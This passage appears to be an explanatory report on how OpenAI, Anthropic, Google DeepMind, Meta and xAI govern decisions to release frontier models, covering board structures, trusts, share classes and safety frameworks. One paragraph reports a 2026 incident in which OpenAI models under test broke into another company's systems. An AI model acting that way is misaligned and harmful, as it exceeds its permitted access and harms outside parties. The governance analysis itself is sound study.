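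Others thought the directors had simply handled the dismissal badly. They had accused a popular chief executive of dishonesty without giving evidence, had not prepared Microsoft or the staff, and had no permanent successor ready. The law firm WilmerHale, which carried out the outside investigation, found that the board had acted within its authority but hastily, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to answer the concerns. According to OpenAI's summary of the findings, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

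The directors had more evidence than they published. Sutskever later testified that he had written the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Toner said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If employees had known this in November 2023, fewer of them might have signed the letter.

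Poor communication is a weaker explanation for Sutskever's change of sides. He knew the case against Altman better than almost anyone, yet within three days of the dismissal he had signed a letter demanding Altman's return. By then, the company looked likely to collapse. The board's mistakes probably help explain why nearly all the staff turned against it so quickly, but the pressure Tallarita described would have existed even after a well-planned dismissal. Toner and McCauley later concluded that AI companies need outside regulation.

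The episode is weaker evidence about whether the board could have stopped a dangerous model, because the directors had dismissed a chief executive over his honesty. Employees might well have accepted a delay of several weeks for a specific safety reason, but the directors had not asked for one.

### The 2025 restructuring

In late 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors on terms that would turn the money into debt unless the company became a more conventional business without a profit cap, according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*. That December, OpenAI proposed turning the subsidiary into a PBC that the nonprofit would no longer control. The nonprofit would keep only a minority stake and pursue charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science.

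Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, used her authority over nonprofits to begin a review of OpenAI's proposed restructuring in October 2024 and hired an investment bank to advise her. After she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI, the company announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In October 2025, the two attorneys general agreed not to object to the revised plan in return for conditions known as the restructuring agreements.

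The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group PBC. In *Our structure*, OpenAI calls the result the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry. Not For Private Gain, a coalition of campaigners who had opposed the original plan, wrote in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the outcome was much better than the December 2024 proposal but a significant downgrade from the old structure. The table combines the coalition's comparison with OpenAI's figures.

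| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority of the mission | Above profit in all decisions | At best, one interest among several | Sole consideration on safety and security; one interest among several elsewhere |
| Nonprofit's control | Management of the subsidiary | Only a minority shareholder's rights | Appoints the PBC's directors and can block steps on safety and security grounds |
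| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No provision | No separate right |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Uncapped | Uncapped |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, then worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |

### Class N stock

The nonprofit Foundation formally controls the PBC through Class N stock, which only it holds. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), only the Foundation can appoint the PBC's directors, and it can also remove them. The PBC needs the Foundation's written consent to change its stated mission, sell the company or most of its assets, issue more Class N stock, or give other shareholders a vote in electing directors. An investor who bought a majority of the ordinary shares therefore could not install a new board.

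Other shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to Not For Private Gain. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the equity, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors 47%. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation opposes a removal, the removal needs the support of Microsoft and about 84% of the shares that employees and other investors hold. The Foundation would then appoint the replacements. Fear of removal could make directors more cautious about angering these shareholders, which is a greater risk than the shareholders taking over the board.

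The Foundation can also give up its Class N stock. Its own board would make that decision, and most of the board's members are also directors of the PBC.

### The mission-only duty

On safety and security matters, the agreements require directors to consider only the mission, rather than balance interests as directors of a PBC usually would. In the earlier example of a delayed release, a director bound by this rule ignores the $300 million cost to the company and counts only humanity's loss from getting the model later as a reason not to delay.

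A director could still consider revenue indirectly, because it pays for research and the director might sincerely believe that humanity benefits if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals. An outsider would find it hard to tell that belief from a wish to protect the share price. The rule does prevent directors from arguing openly that investors need the income, and it gives a cautious director a strong answer to colleagues who argue this anyway.

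The duty's scope also depends on which decisions count as matters of "safety and security." Releasing a powerful model surely counts. A decision about lobbying could affect public safety just as much, but Not For Private Gain noted that the duty does not explicitly cover it. OpenAI has not published its own interpretation. Before the restructuring, the mission came first in every decision, so nobody had to classify decisions this way.

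Critics have also pointed to a change in the mission's wording. In 2023, OpenAI told the tax authorities that it aimed to build AI that "safely benefits humanity". Its next filing omitted the word "safely", a change that The Conversation described as a significant shift. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) treated the deletion as part of the restructuring. But a summary on a tax form does not define the directors' duties, and changing it did not alter the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, in which the California agreement preserved the mission.

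### The Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) holds the most specific power. OpenAI created it in May 2024 with Altman as a member. He left the committee that September, when Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chairman. The restructuring agreements keep the SSC as a committee of the Foundation's board, outside the PBC.

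The SSC reviews safety and security practices in model development and deployment. It can require precautions, including halting a release, even if the model meets the risk thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities. The PBC also had to sign a contract giving the committee an effective right to approve the PBC's actions on safety and security. Kolter cannot sit on the PBC's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors, including anything about safety.

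The Safety and Security Committee's power to halt a release may be easier to use than the board's power to dismiss the chief executive, which proved ineffective in 2023. Halting a release is a much smaller step. Staff are unlikely to leave over a few weeks' delay, and Microsoft would gain little by hiring them.

But a model can do harm before its release. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, models under test at OpenAI broke into another company's systems. The SSC's oversight extends to development, so it could in principle have required stricter testing conditions if someone had told it about the problem in time. The September 2024 board resolution that details the SSC's powers is not public, and neither is the contract with the PBC.

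### Nearly identical boards

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the PBC's board. OpenAI says the overlap avoids fragmented governance and lets the mission and commercial success advance together. There is also a practical case for it, since directors on both boards know what the business is doing without depending on summaries from executives.

The drawback is that most of the people who hold the Foundation's power to remove PBC directors are PBC directors themselves. If the PBC's board approved a release that the Foundation ought to oppose, nine of the eleven Foundation directors who would have to object would have just taken part in the decision. Their duties differ between the two boards. The California agreement requires them to take annual training on the difference, which the PBC's own compliance chief and outside lawyers provide.

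Only Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, serve on the Foundation's board but not the company's. OpenAI had to add a second such director within a year of the restructuring, and Christiano's appointment on September 9, 2026 came about six weeks before that deadline. In July, the Foundation appointed David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the financial company BNY to both boards. Both companies are OpenAI customers.

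Other directors also have business ties to OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review by campaigners one year after the agreements, lists several that emerged from court documents. About two months after the restructuring, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held personal stakes. Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, an OpenAI business partner. A director can step aside from a particular vote, and such ties do not prove that anyone acted improperly. But the PBC's board decides which of its own members are independent, and OpenAI describes every Foundation director except Altman as independent.

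### The end of the profit cap

All shareholders in the PBC now own ordinary stock with no limit on its value. It is hard to say how much the old cap was limiting their returns. When the restructuring closed, Microsoft's 27% was worth about $135 billion, roughly ten times the more than $13 billion it had invested. That was far below the 100-times cap, though OpenAI had said it expected later investors to accept lower caps. The nonprofit therefore loses most if OpenAI becomes vastly more valuable, because profits above the cap would have gone to it and now belong to shareholders in proportion to their holdings.

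In exchange, the Foundation received its 26% stake and a warrant, which entitles it to additional shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The restructuring implied a valuation of about $500 billion, so if OpenAI issued no new shares, it would have to be worth more than $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain argued that the warrant could bias the SSC towards speed when the public would benefit from caution. The old design carried a similar risk, since the nonprofit would have received everything above the cap. The Foundation also has a financial reason for caution, because a disaster could wipe out the value of its shares. The mission-only duty is meant to keep financial considerations out of safety decisions.

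The nonprofit also lost its special claim over AGI. Microsoft's earlier licence to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could in theory have decided not to commercialise it. The new terms extend Microsoft's rights to AGI. To prevent commercialisation, the nonprofit would now have to act through the Safety and Security Committee or replace the public benefit corporation's directors.

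OpenAI's need for capital has since grown. Infobae's *OpenAI cerró 2025 con ingresos de USD 13.000 millones* (2026) reported that the company had revenue of $13 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, and that it had confidentially filed for a public share sale. Class N stock gives no power to make new shareholders provide more money if they dislike the board's decisions.

### How the SSC has used its powers

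Kolter gave the best available evidence in May 2026, when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models, and that its requests for more information before a final review had delayed models many other times. He reported no pushback from the company. Not For Private Gain (2026) quoted the testimony in a review of OpenAI's compliance and called it encouraging.

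This is sworn testimony that the committee does more than approve what executives have already decided. But Kolter had a reason to present the committee as effective, since Musk was accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission. The public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. A three-day delay to finish a report would be much weaker evidence than a two-month delay that led to new safeguards.

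Executives can also hold a model back without the committee. In September 2026, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised security concerns. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). Beaumont's report does not mention the SSC. The delay came two months after the Hugging Face incident, when OpenAI was under heavy public pressure, so it is unclear how much the governance structure contributed.

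The committee's members are part-time directors, and reviewing a frontier developer's testing and security takes a lot of work. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence of dedicated staff to help them, although the Foundation had hired people to make grants. Taylor testified that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, which the Foundation need not carry out itself, but his answer fits the campaigners' worry that the Foundation leaves oversight to the company it is supposed to oversee.

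The SSC may have help that has not been made public. The PBC must provide the Foundation with reasonable staff, services and access to its models free of charge, and if they disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. The committee may therefore already rely on PBC employees. But those employees ultimately report to the executives whose decisions the committee reviews, so they are a poor substitute for staff of its own. The Foundation could easily afford to hire some, since its stake was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026.

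Christiano's appointment gave the committee more technical expertise. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center and later worked on model evaluation for the US government. The OpenAI Foundation described him as willing to challenge prevailing assumptions. He can attend PBC board meetings but cannot vote.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, released on the day of his appointment, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three years. He did not think that the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believed that OpenAI could do much better, and wrote that his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its practices. He argued that people should judge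 OpenAI by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

OpenAI has published little that would let them do that for the SSC. The restructuring agreements require the PBC to report publicly at least once a year on its progress towards the mission. OpenAI had not published a report when the campaigners completed their review in September 2026, and does not seem to have done so by early December, more than thirteen months after the restructuring. Not For Private Gain had asked for the report to explain when the committee had used its authority, what staff it had and how it learned of incidents.

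### Musk v. Altman and the attorneys general

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a competing company, challenged the conversion in court. He had donated $38 million to the nonprofit and alleged that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity into a business for private gain. OpenAI's leaders replied that Musk had wanted control for himself and had sued to damage a competitor.

On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial, the jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the verdict, and Musk's lawyer said he would appeal. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), the jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form, so they never considered whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. The case did not settle whether the for-profit business had betrayed the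 nonprofit's purpose.

The attorneys general are better placed to enforce that purpose. Bonta can expect at least 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission, a significant reduction in the rights of Class N stock or a move out of California. He can hire experts to examine the proposal at the Foundation's expense. Members of a Foundation board committee must be available to meet his office twice a year, and senior PBC staff every quarter. These terms don't give him a veto, so if he objects, he has to persuade OpenAI or go to court.

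The meetings do not seem to have given Bonta the information he wanted about the Hugging Face incident. On November 16, 2026, he sued both the Foundation and the PBC. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted messages. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had engaged constructively with his office and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified.

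Bonta brought the case under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which also apply to companies without a nonprofit parent. A court could rule for him without deciding whether OpenAI's directors had met their mission-only duty.

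## Anthropic's trust and founder control elsewhere

Anthropic has no nonprofit parent. Its seven co-founders had all worked at OpenAI, and one of them, Dario Amodei, wrote most of OpenAI's charter, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. They set up Anthropic as a public benefit corporation (PBC) with stockholders and a conventional board, but gave an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), the right to elect most of the directors. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, under terms that also give the founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to stockholders. Founders hold most of the votes at Google, Meta and SpaceX too, but those companies have no such trust.

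### How the trust works

Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust into the documents for a funding round in 2021 and announced the present one in September 2023. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains the reasoning. PBC law allows directors to weigh the public's interests, but only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them, so directors still have every incentive to put stockholders first. Anthropic's answer was to create "a different kind of stockholder", one with no money at stake. It works as follows:

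1. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which pays nothing and generally carries no vote on ordinary matters.
2. Class T stock lets the trust elect and remove certain directors. Their number was to grow as Anthropic passed set dates and fundraising targets, and to reach a majority of the board within four years.
3. These directors sit on the board with the others. The board as a whole supervises the chief executive and can dismiss him.
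4. The trust must receive notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company.

The fourth power is weaker than its counterpart at OpenAI, where the nonprofit must consent in writing before the company can be sold. Anthropic's trustees have a right to be informed, but they can act on that information only through the directors they elect.

The trust is meant to have five trustees, with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, and neither investors nor the public have a say in who joins.

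The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive or any other employee. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed this two weeks after OpenAI's crisis, in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* interprets the 2026 prospectus the same way. To remove Amodei, trustees would have to persuade a majority of the board or replace enough directors to obtain one. Anthropic did not expect them to intervene in daily business. It wanted them to concentrate on extreme events, for example by giving leaders reason to test new models for catastrophic risks instead of putting market leadership above everything else.

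The extra step makes a sudden dismissal less likely. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told worried clients and investors in November 2023 that what had happened at OpenAI could not happen at Anthropic. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with the company while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she could imagine it happening there, though she supported the experiment. Hadfield seems right about the formal powers, since a majority of Anthropic's directors can dismiss its chief executive, just as OpenAI's did.

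### From one seat to a majority

In December 2023 the trust had the right to elect one of five directors. TIME reported in May 2024 that this would rise to two in July and three in November, because Anthropic had already passed the fundraising targets. The trust appointed Jay Kreps, who runs the data company Confluent, that same May and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, a year later. In April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan of the drug maker Novartis joined the board, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust were a majority, about 17 months after the trust could first have had one.

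Good directors are hard to find, and the trust's appointees still became a majority well before the four-year deadline in 2027. But because of the delay, they were apparently not yet a majority in February 2026, when Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a commitment to pause development unilaterally if safeguards were inadequate. A trust-appointed majority might have approved the change anyway, and the trustees' views on it are not publicly known.

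It is also unclear which directors made up the trust's majority in April. In mid-2026, Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, reviewed the company's announcements of board appointments. Those for Kreps and Hastings named the trust as the appointing body, but the one for Chris Liddell, a former White House official who joined in February, did not. Kingston first assumed that Liddell was the fourth trust appointee, then decided that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, was more likely. If so, the trust's majority depended on an executive whom the board supervises. Kreps left in May, leaving three trust appointees among the six remaining directors.

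By the listing, Anthropic's trust had the right to elect four of seven directors. The rules for one of those four seats are trickier than those for the rest, according to thezvi. Without that seat, the trust would elect only three directors, short of a majority.

The trustees have changed almost completely too. The original five were:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who still chairs the trust
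- Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation
- Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action
- Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board
- Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures, a charity

Matheny and Christiano left within a year. Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, joined in 2025. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined in January 2026 as Bahl and Robinson left. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined that July. In mid-2026 Kingston counted three trustees, Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke, and did not mention Cuéllar. Even with him, the trust would have had four of its intended five members.

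None of these trustees specializes in keeping AI systems under control. Kingston thought the trustees represented foreign policy and economic disruption well but loss of control much less, although Bernanke had endorsed a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. thezvi concluded from the prospectus that the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees can choose directors without much technical knowledge, but they probably need a lot of it to decide that directors have misjudged a dangerous model and must be removed.

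### The shares at the listing

According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The company has five classes of common stock, and which class an investor owns matters more than how many shares they own.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share in the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, staff | One per share; 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
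| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company with the seven founders as members | 50.1% of general votes, from a single share | No |
| N | Strategic partners, including Google and Amazon | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| T | The LTBT | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

Anthropic and OpenAI both have Class N shares, but Anthropic's keep large investors from voting, while OpenAI's give its nonprofit control.

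The Class F share's weight adjusts at each vote so that it always carries 50.1% of the votes, however many Class A shares the company issues, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Each founder has one vote on how Founder LLC uses the share, and in principle a majority decides. Any four of the seven founders can therefore settle an ordinary stockholder vote, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, but Amodei cannot do so alone.

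Each founder also has about 1.6% of the total vote through personally held ordinary shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* and its companion article on insiders' shares. Seven such holdings add about 11 percentage points to the 50.1%, giving the founders roughly 61% if they all vote the same way. They decide every board seat that the trust does not fill. In 2023, by contrast, Anthropic had reserved a seat for a director elected by its later investors.

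Anthropic says it chose this arrangement because the seven are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It told investors that the structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their short- or long-term financial interests, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reported. In its prospectus, Anthropic also says that the structure has no direct precedent among public companies and could make an unwanted takeover harder, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. A buyer with no interest in safety could not simply buy control on the stock market.

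However, the founders have a financial interest, since each holds shares worth tens of billions of dollars at the listing price. They have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity, which reduces what they would personally gain from a rushed release. But a founder with ambitious charitable plans may still care a lot about the share price.

If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without payment and the founders' control ends. Class A holders would then elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. The board would divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. Staggered terms slow an outsider's attempt to replace a board. The trust would keep its appointment rights and, without a founder bloc to contend with, would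 be much more powerful than it is now.

The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members at the time of the filing were Narasimhan and Liddell. It covers similar issues to OpenAI's SSC, but it belongs to the company's own board and has no publicly known power to halt a release by itself. Neither member comes from AI research, but Narasimhan has overseen the approval of more than 35 medicines, which is relevant experience in deciding when a potentially harmful product is safe enough to sell.

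The trustees must have no financial stake in Anthropic, but the rule does not cover the directors they elect. Financial Express reported that Hastings, the lead independent director, holds a small number of shares and that a charitable fund he set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million worth in the share sale. It also reported that Liddell proposed to buy $3 million worth.

Because the trust alone elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some rules on independent directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee for board nominations and corporate governance. Most listed companies could not put their president on that committee.

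### Who would win a dispute over a release

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that delaying a model would cost Anthropic $300 million. Public shareholders want it released at once.

The structure works best when the founders and the trust both prefer to wait. The shareholders cannot overrule them, because even if they all voted together, they could not change a single director. They could sell their shares or sue, but PBC law strongly protects the directors.

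The outcome of a conflict between the founders and the trust is harder to predict. The founders run the company, so the release goes ahead unless the board stops it. The trustees cannot order a delay, but they can raise their concerns with the four directors they elect, who can outvote the other three if they all agree. However, those directors owe their duties to the corporation and its stated purpose, and they may honestly disagree with the trustees. The trust's remaining option is to replace them. Appointing directors took it many months in calmer conditions, and it would have only days here. The new directors would then have to overrule the founders almost immediately. Because customers use Anthropic's models over the internet, the board could still withdraw a model after release, but it could not undo harm already done.

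The founders could not remove the trust's directors through an ordinary vote, but they could threaten to leave, and much of the staff might follow. The same pressure, called amoral drift, helped to defeat OpenAI's board in 2023. The trust's four directors can formally overrule the founders if they vote together. In practice they would also need a good part of the staff to accept the decision, which is easier to imagine for a delay of a few weeks than for the dismissal of Amodei.

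If instead the founders and the trust agree to release a model, nobody else in the structure can stop them. A pension fund that thinks the model is dangerous has as little influence as a hedge fund that wants it sold immediately. The arrangement protects the public from impatient investors, but not from a mistake that founders and trustees share.

The founders might also disagree. If they reach no majority, the Class F vote generally follows the split among Class A holders, provided enough founders take part. Public investors could then decide who fills the founders' share of the board seats. They would not directly decide on a release, because directors and executives make that decision.

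Suppliers can put pressure on a company even if they have no votes in it. TIME asked in 2024 whether Anthropic's structure could withstand pressure from Amazon and Google, which had provided most of the $7 billion the company had raised in the previous year. Anthropic has since committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, by thezvi's count. That includes $111 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon, which it owes whether or not it uses the capacity. These commitments would make a long pause in sales very expensive, but Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in mid-2026, so it could easily afford the $300 million delay in the example.

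### Changing or removing the trust

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and said in 2023 that it was not ready to recommend it to others. It wanted to be able to correct mistakes, while making it hard for anyone to abolish the trust just when it was needed. There are three ways to amend the arrangement:

- The trustees and Anthropic's board can agree on a change.
- The trustees and the other stockholders can agree on one.
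- A large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent.

The third route is meant to guard against trustees who misuse their position. The required supermajority rises as the trust gains power, on the theory that the company will have less need to experiment and the stakes will be higher. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, described the same safeguard in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

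Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran a website tracking AI companies' safety practices, thought this route might make the trust meaningless. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), he argued that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The company had not published the trust agreement or the size of the supermajority. If a few large investors could form a supermajority, the trustees would keep their power only as long as those investors tolerated it. Israel partly answered this concern by telling TIME that Amazon and Google had no voting shares and would not count towards the supermajority.

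The listing changed who could use this route, which reportedly requires 85% of voting power. If the general voting weights apply, outside investors fall far short of that without the founders. The founders hold about 61%, so they would need another 24 points, or roughly three-fifths of everyone else's votes.

Employees may make it easier for the founders to overrule the trust. Their Class E shares carry votes on special matters, almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Stein-Perlman's worry about investors has therefore become less serious, but the trust is now exposed to the company's leaders and employees. The same groups combined against the board in OpenAI's crisis. However, employees who pledge stock to charity may care more than most about the mission,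 and they might refuse to help the founders.

Someone also has to be able to act if the trustees neglect their job. The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can go to court, but the LTBT is a purpose trust, which serves an aim, in this case the same one as Anthropic's, instead of particular people. According to Morley and colleagues, the company can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. The trustees might have to oppose these same parties, who would have good reason to sue trustees who obstructed the business and much less reason to sue trustees who let a dangerous release pass. Members of the public cannot sue, and no attorney general has an agreement with Anthropic like the one that gives California regular meetings with OpenAI.

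### What the trustees have done so far

Little is publicly known about what the trust has done beyond appointing directors and new trustees. There is no public report of trustees delaying, changing or stopping a release. When Amodei defended Anthropic's record in autumn 2026, his examples of costly decisions made for safety included delaying Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, and filtering biological information aggressively. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post on thezvi that reports these examples, accepts that the decisions were costly but suggests that other considerations forced the company to make several of them. Amodei did not credit the trust with any of the decisions he listed.

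Anthropic's trustees may still have given advice that mattered. OpenAI's SSC twice asked for delays, which became public only because its chairman had to testify in a lawsuit. Anthropic's trustees have not had to testify in a comparable case. They may also have had little to object to, if executives were already making cautious decisions. But the trust has never visibly disagreed with management, so its ability to act as a check on them remains untested.

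Many outsiders dispute Anthropic's view of itself as cautious. The day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, said in a statement headed "MisAnthropic" that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. Mint reports that the signatories included Oliver Hart, the Nobel laureate who described amoral drift with Luigi Zingales, and that some signatories wanted to slow AI down while others wanted to speed it up. They accused Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win over investors and staff while retreating from earlier promises, including its promise to pause. The center also alleged that Anthropic had tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York.

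Such complaints are mainly about decisions by executives and directors, but the trust exists to influence who the directors are. If the critics are right, the trustees either agreed with the retreat or failed to prevent it. Anthropic's defenders can reply that no structure could make a company stop while its competitors continued, and that the trust's directors may reasonably have concluded that pausing alone would help nobody.

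### Founder control at Google, Meta and SpaceX

The other large American developers are conventional corporations or parts of them. Their boards can in principle order a delay, but founders choose the directors.

| Developer | Who decides board elections | Who outside management could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation's SSC |
| Anthropic | The LTBT for four seats, the founders for three | A board majority, if the trust's directors agree |
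| Google DeepMind | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, through Alphabet | Alphabet's board, while Page and Brin support it |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | In practice, nobody inside the company |
| xAI | Elon Musk, through SpaceX | In practice, nobody inside the company |

Google DeepMind came closest to having a structure like Anthropic's trust. When Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014, it agreed at the founders' request to create an ethics board, but it never named the members. DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for more independence. They argued that a single company should not control AI as powerful as they hoped to build, and they proposed, among other options, a legal structure like those nonprofits use. Google ended the talks in 2021 without granting them more independence. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory.

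DeepMind had little leverage when it sought independence from Google, which owned it outright and paid for its research. Google would have had to give up control it had already bought. Anthropic's founders put the first version of their trust into the investment documents in 2021, when investors who disliked the idea could decline to invest. This difference in timing probably explains the different outcomes better than any difference in how much the two groups of founders cared about safety.

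Google's founders, Page and Brin, control its parent company, Alphabet, through shares with ten votes each, which gave them just over half of all votes in 2025. Neither is chief executive, so they could back a board that wanted to overrule management. This makes Alphabet somewhat different from companies whose controlling shareholder also runs them. But nothing obliges Page and Brin to put safety first, and the board's legal duty is to Alphabet and its stockholders.

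Meta's controlling shareholder, Zuckerberg, is also its chief executive and board chair. He has about 61% of the votes, again through ten-vote shares, so a proposal he opposed would fail even if every other shareholder supported it. Shareholder activists tried for years to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and the company pushed back. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, The Straits Times reported. The payment does not show that the activists' proposals would have prevented the harm, but it suggests that outside shareholders can sometimes see an expensive problem that a controlling founder is free to dismiss.

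This kind of control can also help safety. Zuckerberg could hold back a profitable model, and no investor could remove him for it. Anthropic's founders rely on the same protection, but Anthropic has two checks that Meta lacks if the person in control is wrong. Four founders have to agree on how to cast the controlling vote, and they still do not choose most of the board.

Musk has a similar position at SpaceX, which bought his AI company, xAI, in February 2026. He is SpaceX's chief executive, and its share sale later that year concentrated power in him. To stop a new version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, the board would have to overrule him, even though he decides whether its members keep their seats.

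xAI did begin with a more unusual legal form. Musk set it up in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC, with a stated purpose of producing a positive effect on society. The company gave up that status by May 2024, without announcing it, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its own mission. No trust or nonprofit had the power to object.

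## Safety frameworks and the decision to release a model

Directors who can stop a release need a way to judge when to do so. Frontier developers have tried to provide one by publishing safety frameworks, which link levels of dangerous capability to the safeguards a model must have. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The companies wrote these rules themselves and can change them, as all three have done.

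### From a threshold to safeguards

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability if it could give someone with basic technical training meaningfully more help in making a known weapon than the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process through laboratory equipment without a person. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also separates known weapons from new ones. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has Critical Capability Levels for severe risks and, since April 2026, lower Tracked Capability Levels for significant ones.

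OpenAI sets thresholds only for capabilities that could cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be plausible, measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas currently qualify: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI.

Next, the developer tests the model. OpenAI begins with automated tests and decides in advance which scores would suggest that the model has crossed a threshold. The testers use a version that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker would look for ways around refusals. If the results are unclear, OpenAI can bring in experts or commission laboratory studies. It treats any result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, since users may later find better ways to draw them out.

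Google sets an "alert threshold" below each Critical Capability Level, so that a model should trigger the alert before it becomes dangerous. If a model reaches the threshold but Google decides that it is still far from the dangerous level, Google may move the threshold. This is sensible if the original threshold was too cautious, but the company is then changing its own safeguard after a model has triggered it.

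Anthropic relies less on fixed tests. It says it cannot yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it recommends that developers make a strong argument that the risk is low. It acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument.

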